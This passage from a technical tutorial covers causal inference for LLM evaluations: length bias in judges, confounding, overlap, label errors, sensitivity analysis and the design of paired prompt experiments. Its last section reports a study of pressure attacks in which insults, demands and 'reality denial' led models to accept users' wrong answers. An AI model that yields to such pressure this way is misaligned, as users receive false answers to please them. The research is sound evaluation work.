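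*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves the related result that a partial dependence plot shows an input's *natural direct effect* on the model's own output. This is the effect of changing one input while the others keep the values they had before the change. In the earlier CV example, if an analyst fitted a small model to predict the scores from gender, education and experience, the plot for gender would estimate a direct effect. To estimate the total effect, the analyst would have to leave out the mediators, education and experience, and adjust only for the confounders.

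### Controlling for response length

Developers often compare chat models by having another model judge their answers, and such judges tend to prefer long answers. AlpacaEval, a benchmark with 805 instructions, reports how often a judge prefers the tested model's answer to a baseline model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that the baseline, a version of GPT-4, won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

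Their remedy was a logistic regression, which turns a sum of terms into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(m wins) = logistic[ θₘ − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL / sd(ΔL)) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

Here m is the tested model and b is the baseline. The θ terms stand for the models' general ability, ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, and γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x. The ψ terms allow this difficulty to affect the two models differently. Because tanh flattens out, further increases in length matter less and less. The controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over the instructions when the length term in the fitted regression is set to zero. It was 41.9% for the concise version and 51.6% for the detailed version.

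The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is limited support for the adjustment, because the difference had a p-value of 0.07 and human voters may favour long answers too. A few months later, LMSYS (2024), the group behind the Arena, added length and formatting to its own regression. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and sentiment, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

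Dubois and colleagues call length both a confounder and a mediator, but in their causal graph it is a mediator. The treatment is which model wrote the answer, and the model affects the answer's length. Length is therefore a descendant of the treatment and should not be in Z if the aim is to estimate a total effect. They instead estimate the direct effect at a length difference of zero, which is how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

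If we want to know how much length itself raises the judge's score, then length is the treatment. The main confounder is content, because answers with more useful information tend to be both longer and better. Length would instead be a confounder if the treatment were another feature of the answer, such as a friendly tone, and answers written to be long also tended to be friendly.

Content also complicates estimating the direct effect, which requires adjusting for common causes of the mediator and the outcome. The AlpacaEval regression has terms for the model and the instruction but not for the content of each answer. If a model's longer answers win because they cover more, φ will include some of the effect of that coverage, and setting the length term to zero will remove it.

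Two later studies suggest that the size of this problem varies. In *Play Favorites* (2025), judges' scores rose with length, but the association effectively disappeared once the regression included human scores for the same answers. Length seems to have been mostly a proxy for qualities that people also valued, though the human raters may have shared the judges' preference for length.

In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), by contrast, suppressing internal features related to empathy in a Gemma model lowered its cognitive empathy score from a GPT-4o judge by 0.40 points. After adjusting for response length and prompt, the drop was 0.13 and not statistically significant. The judge gave longer responses higher scores, but a separate empathy classifier did not. The paper treats length as a potential mediator and says that adjusting for it cannot rule out other changes caused by the intervention.

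Some developers still use the AlpacaEval method. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the regression to its own judge and calls length a confounding factor. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports the correlation between human and model scores with and without a control for length, but only as a robustness check, not as a causal analysis.

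*MeditronFO* (2026) compares medical models by matching answers on length. Its main model beat a rival on 58.8% of 516 questions according to one judge, and on 56.9% of the questions where the two answers differed in length by at most 20%. In four other comparisons, each between a fine-tuned model and the model it came from, only 6 to 50 questions had answers of similar length, too few for a useful check. Regression would have returned an estimate even with so few similar answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) criticizes AlpacaEval for returning an estimate without checking whether each model produced both long and short answers.

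Lack of overlap can also be deliberate. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, so the win rate was 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%.

OpenAI estimates the effect of length by experiment. Its HealthBench evaluations score answers to health questions against lists of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the results. It then adjusts each score by a fixed amount per character above or below 2,000:

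adjusted score = s − c · (L − 2,000)

where s is the original score, L the length and c the slope. On the main HealthBench evaluation, the penalty is 2.99 points for every 500 extra characters:

| Model | Mean length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
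| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 falls from first place to last. Changing the verbosity setting avoids the confounding from comparing different models or questions, but a model told to write more usually adds content too. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) acknowledges this problem with its own slope, which it estimated by prompting two models for concise, default and detailed answers. It applied the slope to ten models and describes the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis that does not remove the influence of length. The ranking stayed the same on cases built from real patient records and changed slightly on standardised ones.

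The adjustment also assumes that one slope fits every model. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses OpenAI's slope for a medical model from another developer. The model's answers on the hard version of HealthBench average about 4,100 characters, so the penalty is about 16 points. That penalty is fair only if extra text raises this model's scores as much as it raised those of OpenAI's models.

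The relationship between length and score may also be nonlinear. *MDIA* (2026) examined 525 answers from a multi-agent medical system on HealthBench Professional. The mean score before the length penalty was 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters, 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000, and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. The developers then instructed the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and the average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789.

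## Checking the assumptions behind adjustment

The adjusted estimate of 2 points for politeness is correct only under four assumptions. Difficulty must be the only confounder, both polite and impolite questions must occur at each level of difficulty, the labels must be accurate, and the analyst must not have adjusted for a mediator or opened a path through a collider. All four can fail when the data are text, and only some of the failures are detectable.

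### Unmeasured confounders

Suppose that experienced users write more politely and include more of the details the model needs. Among equally hard questions, the polite ones would then contain more detail, and the adjusted estimate of politeness's effect would include the effect of that detail. This violates conditional ignorability, but the violation cannot be detected from the counts and accuracies in the logs, because they could be exactly the same if politeness itself had the effect.

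Studies of language models have an advantage over studies of human readers because every confounder must act through the model's input or the choice of model, and the company could have recorded both. But if it kept only the questions, it can't adjust for the earlier conversation, the developer's standing instructions or the version of the model that answered.

Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, propose a test that can detect some missing confounders. The analyst predicts the treatment from selected parts of the text, predicts the outcome from the same parts and the treatment, and checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are independent. If they are not, the selected parts are insufficient. Independent errors do not show that the parts are sufficient, because the outcome model includes the treatment and so attributes a missing confounder's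 average influence to the treatment. The test can then detect the confounder only through subtler effects, such as a difference in the spread of the errors. The test also assumes that the noise in the outcome is unrelated to the treatment and the text, which suits a continuous score better than a right-or-wrong answer.

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, ran into this problem with programs that improve a prompt by repeatedly rewriting it. Their main dataset has 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from one such program, DSPy. The treatment is whether a rewrite raised some feature of the prompt, such as the amount of irrelevant information, and the outcome is the change in accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They weighted the pairs by inverse probability, based on the state of the prompt before the rewrite, including its length, number of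 worked examples and accuracy so far. They capped the weights at 10, which makes the estimates more stable but leaves some of the measured confounding in place.

The weighting changed the estimates by 0.018 on average. Of 60 combinations of feature and task type, 11 were significant at the 5% level, and 2 remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. On sequential reasoning tasks, rewrites that added irrelevant information were associated with a loss of 6.0 percentage points, and rewrites that encouraged self-monitoring were associated with a gain of 6.2 points.

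Gong and Wen decline to call these results causal. After earlier prompts have failed, optimizers tend to insert instructions about how to answer, and the analysis does not measure that search history. Rewrites also combine several edits. In 24% of the pairs, the new text contained both step-by-step wording and instructions of the "make sure to" kind. Adjusting for every confounder would not solve this second problem, because the estimate would still describe the effect of a typical combination of edits, and making one of them alone might have a different effect.

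### Too little text or too much

Adjusting for too little of a question's text leaves confounding, but an analyst who adjusts for all of it, for instance through an embedding, has no overlap. Identical questions can't differ in politeness, so the propensity score would always be 0 or 1. Gui and Veitch identify this as the central difficulty of estimating the effects of a text's properties.

A representation can cause this problem without containing the whole text. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove a limit on overlap. Let e be the propensity score given the representation, and let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve in predicting the treatment from it. Then for any α between 0 and ½:

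P(α ≤ e ≤ 1 − α) ≤ R / α

Suppose a share s of the questions have propensity scores between α and 1 − α. Even the best guess about whether one of these questions is polite is wrong with probability at least α, so the lowest achievable error rate, R, must be at least α · s. If a classifier can recognise polite questions with an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of the questions can have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

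In the worked example, a classifier given only the difficulty would be wrong 20% of the time. If a classifier given the representation had a lower error rate, that would mean the representation contains signs of politeness itself. A higher rate would mean the representation is missing some information about the difficulty. In a real study, nobody knows what the rate should be.

The visible symptom is a pile of propensity scores near 0 and 1. Neubrander and colleagues simulated documents with a true effect of 0.5 and estimated it by inverse-probability weighting, using the topics that a topic model found in each document:

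| What the analyst adjusted for | Scores outside 0.1–0.9 | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.110 |
| All topics | 99.98% | 0.090 |
| Topics found after deleting the words that define the treatment | 1.7% | 0.009 |
| All topics, with everything that predicts the treatment erased | about 0% | 0.110 |

The last row has almost perfect overlap but no reduction in bias. Confounders also predict the treatment, so removing everything that predicts it also removes the information the analyst needs to adjust for. Dropping the texts with extreme scores does not solve the problem either. Zhang and Cai object that this discards valid cases without making the remaining groups alike, and it also changes the population the estimate applies to.

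Gui and Veitch propose to discard only the part of the text that reflects the treatment and nothing else, such as a "please" that has no connection with the topic. They keep the parts that reflect other properties, alone or in combination with the treatment. Nobody can mark these parts in a real document, so they replace the text X with two numbers. A language model learns to predict the outcome Y from the text, with one output for treated texts (A = 1) and another for untreated ones (A = 0):

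η(X) = (Q(0, X), Q(1, X)), where Q(a, X) = E[Y | A = a, X]

Two texts with the same pair of predictions count as alike, whatever their wording. The analyst estimates the propensity score from these two numbers and puts everything into a doubly robust formula. The quantity estimated is a direct effect for the treated texts:

E[ E[Y | η(X), A = 1] − E[Y | η(X), A = 0] | A = 1 ]

The adjustment is valid if the text divides into parts as described, if the remaining parts don't determine the treatment, and if readers always perceive the tone the writer intended.

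Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, where the true effect was 1 or 0. Across eight settings, the method's average absolute bias ranged from 0.002 to 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for the outcome model alone. The method's 95% confidence intervals were too narrow, containing the true effect in only 57% to 87% of runs, but the outcome model's intervals contained it in at most 2%. Gui and Veitch also applied the method to consumer complaints. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a timely response, but after adjustment, politeness appeared to raise that probability by 20 points.

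When Neubrander and colleagues tested the same method on another set of Amazon reviews, only 2% to 6% of the documents had propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. In the setting with a yes-or-no outcome and weak confounding, two versions of the method had biases of 0.17 and 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the raw comparison. Their remedy is to mask the words that define the treatment while the language model learns its representation, so that "I loved this book" becomes "I [MASK] this book". Masking reduced the bias to 0.03 in that setting, but when confounding was strong, it reduced the bias only from 0.23 to 0.10. Masking is easiest when a word list defines the treatment. The structure of a request can also make it polite, and then the analyst has to find and hide those cues as well.

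Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, address the extreme case where no treated texts exist. They have a language model rewrite each text, for example to make it angrier, and train a second model on the original texts to predict how people would have responded to the new version. If the outcome is a language model's own output, researchers don't need the second model because they can run the model under study on the rewritten text.

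### Errors in the labels

The worked example treated each question's difficulty as known. Now suppose that whoever labelled the questions got 20% of them wrong, at random. Of the 400 polite easy questions, 320 keep the label "easy", and 20 of the 100 polite hard questions join them. The model answered 288 + 10.4 = 298.4 of these 340 questions correctly, on average, or 87.8%. The same calculation for the other cells gives:

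| | Polite | Not polite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled easy | 340 questions, 87.8% correct | 160 questions, 69.0% correct | 18.8 |
| Labelled hard | 160 questions, 71.0% correct | 340 questions, 52.2% correct | 18.8 |

The adjusted estimate is therefore 18.8 points, although the true effect is 2. The raw gap of 24.8 points contained 22.8 points of bias, and adjustment removed only 6 of them, about a quarter. Among the questions labelled easy, 94% of the polite ones are easy but only half of the impolite ones are, so the comparison still mixes the two levels of difficulty. With 10% of the labels wrong, the estimate would be 12.7 points, and with 5% wrong it would be 8.1.

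If the errors are random and the analyst knows their rate, the true figures can be recovered. Let E be the number of polite questions that are really easy. Then 0.8E + 0.2(500 − E) = 340, so E = 400. Let C be the number of those easy questions answered correctly. Then 0.8C + 0.2(412 − C) = 298.4, so C = 360, and 360 out of 400 is the original 90%. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of interviews that relies on scores from language models, uses a more general method. It adds more noise to the scores in proportion to their unreliability, measures how the estimates change, and extrapolates back to zero noise. After this correction, the most important predictor stayed the same, but some others lost significance.

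Errors in recording the treatment or the outcome can hide an effect. In an example from *How do causal assumptions work?* (2026), misrecording which hospitals used a programme and how some newborns died shrinks an effect of −0.3 to −0.09. The direction of the bias depends on which cases are misrecorded. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug study in which annotators recorded adverse events and the true coefficient was 1.0. Random errors reduced the estimate to 0.62. The estimate was 0.37 with an annotator who missed events mainly in the treated group and 1.43 with one who missed them mainly in the control group, although both were highly accurate overall. A judge that grades answers to polite questions more leniently would cause the same kind of bias in the company's study.

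Gong and Wen got their treatment labels from GPT-4o, which scored each prompt on 12 features. They expected 19 correlations between these scores and simple measurements of the text, and found 7. They used word count as the measurable counterpart of irrelevant information, but on sequential tasks they found a gain of 9.7 points for longer prompts and a loss of 6.0 points for prompts with more irrelevant information, so either word count or the GPT-4o score, or both, must be a poor measure of what it stands for.

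*RAW* (2026), a study of refusals by deployed models, calculates how many wrong treatment labels would overturn each result in the worst case. Applied to the politeness example, the calculation starts from the adjusted accuracies of 71% and 69%. Suppose a share ε of the questions labelled polite were really impolite, and the model had answered all of those correctly. The truly polite questions would then average only 69% if

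ε = (0.71 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69) = 0.065

So if 6.5% of the "polite" labels were wrong in this way, they could account for the entire effect.

### Adjusting for what the treatment affects

Anything an analyst extracts from the text of a question comes after the writer has chosen the tone. If the company has a language model rate each question's difficulty, polite wording may lower the rating. The rating is then a collider between politeness and difficulty, and adjusting for it can add bias. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) describes the same structure in public comments on AI policy. A writer's concerns about safety and about explainability both shape the comment, so controlling for scores derived from it can add bias beyond ordinary measurement error. The company can check for this by having the model rate polite and impolite versions of the same questions. If the ratings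 differ, it should remove the polite phrases before rating.

The treatment also affects the outcome, and *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (Ni, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) matches on a prediction of the outcome. The researchers assembled 2,075 mental-health questions from four elements (the user's background, the topic, the situation and the tone) and had Llama 3.3 answer them. Annotators found that 6.5% of the answers contained fabricated or incorrect content and 13.2% were missing safety or clinical guidance. In the matching, the failed answers are the "treated" cases. For each comparison, the researchers used a logistic regression to predict failure from three of the elements, paired each failure with a success that had a similar predicted risk, and compared the fourth element within the pairs.

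An ordinary propensity score predicts the treatment, and the comparison is between outcomes. Here the comparison runs backwards, as in a medical case-control study, which starts from patients and healthy people and looks for differences in their past. The hard questions in the politeness example show what such a design can identify. The model got 248 of them wrong, of which 48 (19.4%) were polite, and 252 right, of which 52 (20.6%) were polite. Neither percentage is the effect of politeness on accuracy. But the odds ratio is the same in both directions, since

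(48 × 200) / (52 × 200) = 0.92

is both the odds of politeness among wrong answers relative to right ones and the odds of a wrong answer among polite questions relative to impolite ones. A matched design of this kind can therefore identify an association on the odds-ratio scale. To interpret it causally, the analyst still needs the remaining elements to include every confounder of the one under study.

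Ni and colleagues found that the situations in prompts with missing guidance averaged 21.6 words, compared with 12.9 in their matched controls. This compares the lengths of failures and successes, so it doesn't measure how much the failure rate would fall if users wrote less. The researchers also didn't set length independently. They took some situations from online forums and others from their own lists, so length may be a proxy for other differences between the sources.

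They also found no significant differences in user background. But individual background details, such as being a woman, appeared in only about 2% of the prompts. The matching kept 76 pairs for fabricated content and 135 for missing guidance, so a typical detail would appear in about three to five of the matched prompts, too few to rule out an effect. A stricter search for near-identical prompts found a successful counterpart for only 61 of the 134 fabrications and 66 of the 273 omissions, which is a sign of poor overlap.

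In the study, a program drew the tone and background of each prompt at random, and GPT-4o and human experts then removed implausible combinations. Without that filter, comparing failure rates between tones would have estimated the effect of tone without any matching. The filter can make independently drawn elements correlated, because whether a prompt is kept depends on several of them together.

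### Sensitivity analysis

Since no test can rule out an unmeasured confounder, researchers calculate how strong one would have to be to change the conclusion. Zhang and Small (2026) do this using only the confidence interval in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*. If the interval for a positive effect starts at l, unmeasured factors would have to raise the treated cases' outcomes by at least l, even without the treatment, for the interval to include zero.

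With 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for the politeness effect runs from −4.5 to 8.5 points, so chance alone could explain the estimate. With 100,000 questions in the same proportions, it would run from 1.35 to 2.65. Suppose the hidden confounder is whether a question includes enough detail, and detail raises accuracy by 10 points under either wording. Within a difficulty group, the resulting bias is

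bias = effect of detail × difference in how common detail is

If 60% of the polite questions and 40% of the impolite ones were detailed, the bias would be 10 × 0.2 = 2 points, the entire estimate. A difference of 13.5 percentage points between those shares would be enough for the interval to reach zero. Question difficulty produced the bias of 22.8 points because accuracy is 38 points higher on easy questions than on hard ones, and the share of easy questions is 60 percentage points higher among the polite questions. A hidden confounder that produced less than a tenth of that bias would account for the whole adjusted effect.

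Researchers often compare the confounder that would overturn a result with one they measured. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of which features of language attract positive feedback online, reports that overturning most of its main effects would take a confounder with a partial R² (the share of remaining variation explained) above 0.13. The strongest one it measured had 0.12. This is reassuring only if the study measured the most important confounders. Zhang and Small describe a 1976 study in which cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 160 days longer than the controls (interval 100 to 220). The study had not adjusted for the stage of the disease, and randomised trials later found no effect, even though an unmeasured factor that accounts for 100 days of survival may seem implausible.

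Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, adapt a more general method to text. Any representation of a text omits some information, and they bound the resulting *omitted-variable bias*:

bias² ≤ σ² · ν² · C_Y² · C_D²

Here σ² is the mean squared error of the outcome model, and ν² is the mean squared inverse-probability weight, which grows as overlap worsens. C_Y and C_D measure how much the omitted information would add to the outcome model and to the weights. A richer representation tends to lower σ² and raise ν², so the formula captures the trade-off between including too little text and too much. The *robustness value*, |estimate| / (σν), is how large C_Y · C_D would have to be before the bias could cancel the estimate.

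The raw comparison in the politeness example has σ = 0.441 and ν = 2, so its robustness value is 0.248 / 0.882 = 0.28. Adding difficulty would explain 12% of the squared error (C_Y = 0.34) and raise the mean squared weight by 56% (C_D = 0.75). The bound is then 0.441 × 2 × 0.34 × 0.75 ≈ 0.228, which equals the bias of 22.8 points. After adjustment for difficulty, σ is 0.414, ν is 2.5 and the robustness value is 0.02 / 1.035 = 0.019. The biased estimate has a robustness value about fifteen times as high as the correct one because the bias makes the estimate large.

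The same thing happened in a real study, *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026), which used an experiment as a benchmark. The adjusted estimates for one outcome matched the experiment but looked highly sensitive to a hidden confounder because the true effect was only about 0.03 standard deviations. The estimates for another outcome differed somewhat from the experimental result but looked robust.

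Lin and colleagues tried their method on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial supplied the true difference. With every representation of the posts, the confidence interval included both the true effect and zero. To test how much omitted information could affect one of the better estimates, they left out categories of words such as "exercise" and "healing", and then hid body weights and drug names in the posts. The lower bound stayed above zero after allowing for losses of this size, but it did not account for sampling error, so the direction of the effect remained uncertain.

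## Designing an experiment that changes the prompt

The company in the politeness example could write a polite and an impolite version of each question and run the model on both, instead of comparing the questions in its logs. Before running the model, the company has to decide which questions to sample, how to change them, how often to run each version, what to measure and how to test the difference.

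The company should sample questions at random from the population it cares about, which here is the questions in its logs. Questions from a public exam are easy to grade because they come with an answer key, but the estimate would then apply to exam questions. The company should also choose its outcome before running the experiment. According to *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), the tone of a prompt affects both the accuracy of the answer and the number of output tokens, which the user pays for. If the company measured accuracy, length and cost and then reported whichever had changed, it would find "significant" effects too often.

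### Removing confounding without a full causal graph

Suppose a program tosses a coin for each question and sends the model the polite version on heads and the impolite version on tails. In the logs, difficulty influenced politeness, but now only the coin does. In the causal graph, this deletes every arrow into the treatment. Every backdoor path begins with such an arrow, so no backdoor path remains, not even through a confounder that nobody has thought of. In symbols:

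E[Y | T = 1] = E[Y(1) | T = 1] = E[Y(1)]

The first step follows from consistency, and the second holds because the coin flip is independent of the potential outcomes. The same argument applies to T = 0, so the difference in mean accuracy estimates the average treatment effect. Nobody has to label the questions by difficulty. Running both versions of every question balances the groups exactly, because the polite and impolite groups then contain the same questions.

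Some assumptions remain even with random assignment, which only decides which version of the prompt the model receives. Someone still has to write the versions, and if the polite ones are also clearer, the experiment measures the effect of politeness and clarity together. The researcher also has to know which features are mediators to decide whether they should change with the treatment.

Everything else about the two groups has to be the same. If the company ran all the polite versions on Monday and the impolite ones on Tuesday, an update to the model on Monday night would look like an effect of tone. Alternating polite and impolite calls avoids this, and starting a new conversation for each call keeps one version from influencing the answer to the other. The grader should see a neutral version of each question, so that the tone of the original can't influence the marks.

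### Ways to change a prompt

A *template* is a fixed text with a slot for the question, such as "Please answer the following question: [question]". It makes the same change every time at almost no cost, but it tests only one way of being polite. A *minimal pair* is two texts that differ in as few words as possible, such as "Could you list the side effects?" and "List the side effects." Human editors can write such pairs even when the concept is spread over a whole text, as in CEBaB's restaurant reviews, but this is slow and expensive. A language model can rewrite thousands of questions cheaply, but it may also correct typos or add details, so some researchers compare its rewrites with paraphrases or with texts that it has rewritten twice.

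A *factorial design* combines several changes. With two tones and two lengths, each question has four versions, and the researcher can estimate the effects of tone and length and check whether the effect of one depends on the other.

The company should run the experiment on the model it uses. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) tested four models and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was least accurate with a neutral tone, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was most accurate with polite and other moderate tones.

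### Pairs or separate groups

Suppose politeness raises accuracy from 69% to 71%. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting this (80% power) with a test that would report an effect only 5% of the time if there were none. If it asks some questions politely and different ones impolitely, the number of questions it needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / δ²

where p₁ and p₀ are the two accuracies and δ is the difference between them. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives

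n = 7.84 × (0.71 × 0.29 + 0.69 × 0.31) / 0.02² ≈ 8,230

or 16,460 calls for both groups.

If the model answers both versions of each question, the analyst can compute a difference for each pair. It is +1 if only the polite version gets a correct answer, −1 if only the impolite version does, and 0 if the two results agree. When a share D of the pairs disagree, the variance of this difference is D − δ². With D = 15%:

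n = 7.84 × (D − δ²) / δ² = 7.84 × (0.15 − 0.0004) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,930

That is 5,860 calls, about a third as many. On average, politeness would turn a wrong answer into a right one in about 249 of these pairs and a right answer into a wrong one in about 190. The test compares these two numbers and ignores the pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong.

The saving comes from the tendency of both versions to succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the general formula for comparisons between models, and it applies equally to two versions of a prompt:

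Var(difference in means) = [Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)] / n

If the company paired unrelated questions, the covariance would be zero, 42% of the pairs would disagree, and the company would again need about 8,230 pairs.

The figure of 15% is realistic but not universal. In *Compared to What?*, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical exam questions when the patient's gender changed. Some of those changes may have been from one wrong answer to another, which would not affect accuracy. The company could run a small pilot to estimate its own figure. If 30% of the pairs disagreed, the company would need about 5,870 pairs.

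Pairing isn't always possible. In a live test with customers, each person sends a question once and reads one answer, so a study of how customers react to the answers would need separate groups.

### Repeated runs and temperature

The *temperature* setting controls how often the program picks less probable tokens, and so how much repeated runs of the same prompt differ. To reduce this noise, a researcher can run each version K times and average the results. Miller's sample-size formula then becomes

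n = 7.84 · (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₀²/K) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance of the true effect across questions, and σ₁² and σ₀² are the average variances between runs of the same prompt. Only the noise between runs shrinks as K grows.

Suppose 0.12 of the 0.1496 variance in the paired example is noise between runs, and the remaining 0.0296 is variation in the true effect. If the company had only 1,000 questions, it would need six runs of each version, or 12,000 calls, to detect the 2-point effect. With 2,930 different questions, one run of each version is enough. For a fixed number of calls, new questions always reduce the variance at least as much as repeated runs, so repetition makes sense mainly when questions are scarce or expensive to write.

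*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that noise between runs typically exceeded noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical comparison between models with separate groups and single runs could detect only differences of at least about 11 percentage points. Pairing reduced this threshold to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging over many runs reduced it to between 2 and 4.

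Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to save computation, unless the model will run at that setting in practice. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token. Suppose the probability of a correct answer to a true-or-false question is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Temperature zero turns every probability above one half into 1 and every probability below it into 0, which triples the variance between questions. If the probabilities are spread evenly between one third and 1, the mean accuracy also changes, from 67% to 75%. Temperature zero also doesn't make the results exactly repeatable. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure alone made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

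When the answer is a single token and the model does not reason first, reading off the probability of the correct token removes the sampling noise without extra calls.

### Clusters and wordings

If the company wrote ten polite wordings for each of 300 questions, it would have 3,000 pairs but only 300 independent questions. When one wording helps on a question, the others probably help too. If the differences within a question have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times what it would be for independent pairs, so the 3,000 pairs estimate the mean about as precisely as 545 independent pairs would.

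The simplest remedy is to average the differences for each question and calculate the standard error from the 300 averages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) instead resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, to measure how much the estimate varies. *evalci* (2026) is a software package for paired and clustered analyses. Miller found that correcting for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

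Clustering by question doesn't tell us whether the result would hold for other wordings. If every polite prompt begins with the same "Please answer the following question", adding more questions gives a more precise estimate of the effect of that sentence. To generalise to politeness, the company has to treat its wordings as a sample too. Messing does this for average scores. Adapted to an effect, and without the terms for judges and temperature, the formula is

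Var(estimate) = σ_W²/V + σ_Q²/N + σ_WQ²/(NV) + σ_S²/(NVK)

for V wordings, each applied to N questions and run K times. The first term is the variation in the effect between wordings, the second is the variation between questions, the third is the variation specific to combinations of the two, and the fourth is the noise between runs. Only more wordings can reduce the first term. If the effect has a standard deviation of 2 points across wordings, an experiment with one wording has a standard error of at least 2 points, even with a million questions. With 16 wordings, this part falls to 0.5 points. The company can get most of this benefit without extra calls by assigning one of the 16 wordings to each question at random.

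The effect of wording varies between tasks. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Wording explained only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score, but a 1.4-point range is substantial for someone looking for a 2-point effect. On a safety benchmark, wording explained less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of model used to grade the answers explained 43.8%. A company that uses a model as a grader should therefore try several graders before testing more wordings.

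*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller et al., 2026) tested 12 models on ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle, with 100 runs of each combination. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many there were. Variation between runs of the same prompt accounted for 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in number. With a single run per prompt, much of an apparent effect on the number of ideas could therefore be noise. The 36% includes more than the effect of wording, because several prompts added an example, a persona or a method for finding ideas. Every prompt was about a plastic bottle, so the percentages may differ for other tasks.

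### A factorial study of pressure

An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, used a factorial design to test whether pressure from the user makes a model's answers less accurate. A system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the model to prioritize either accuracy or the user's satisfaction. The user's message could contain any combination of four styles: orders to obey, insults to the model's competence, approval that depended on the answer, and "reality denial", which told the model to accept the user's description of reality. This makes 2 × 2⁴ = 32 prompts for each question.

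The questions came from a pool of about 30,000 multiple-choice items in English and Chinese. Running every version of every item would take about 960,000 calls per model for one outcome. The researchers could then estimate each of the five effects from all the data, because each factor is on in half of the prompts and off in the other half.

They fitted a logistic regression for each model:

logit P(Y = 1) = β₀ + β_S·S + Σₖ βₖ·Dₖ + Σₖ β_Sₖ·S·Dₖ

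S is +1 for the system prompt that puts satisfaction first and −1 for the one that puts accuracy first. Each Dₖ is +1 if a style is present and −1 if it is absent. Going from −1 to +1 is a change of two units, so a main effect multiplies the odds of the outcome by e^(2β). One outcome was whether the answer was correct. The other was whether the model accepted a wrong answer that the user had suggested. The multipliers for the two most consistent factors were:

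| Model | Satisfaction-first prompt: odds of a correct answer | Reality denial: odds of a correct answer | Reality denial: odds of accepting the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 109 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 1.19 (not significant) | 1.23 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.64 | 0.90 (not significant) | 1.64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.36 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.22 | 0.38 | 3.4 |
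| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.26 | 4.9 |

A multiplier of 0.36 would reduce an accuracy of 80% to 59%. The other styles had less consistent effects. Orders to obey made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max more accurate but the other four models less accurate.

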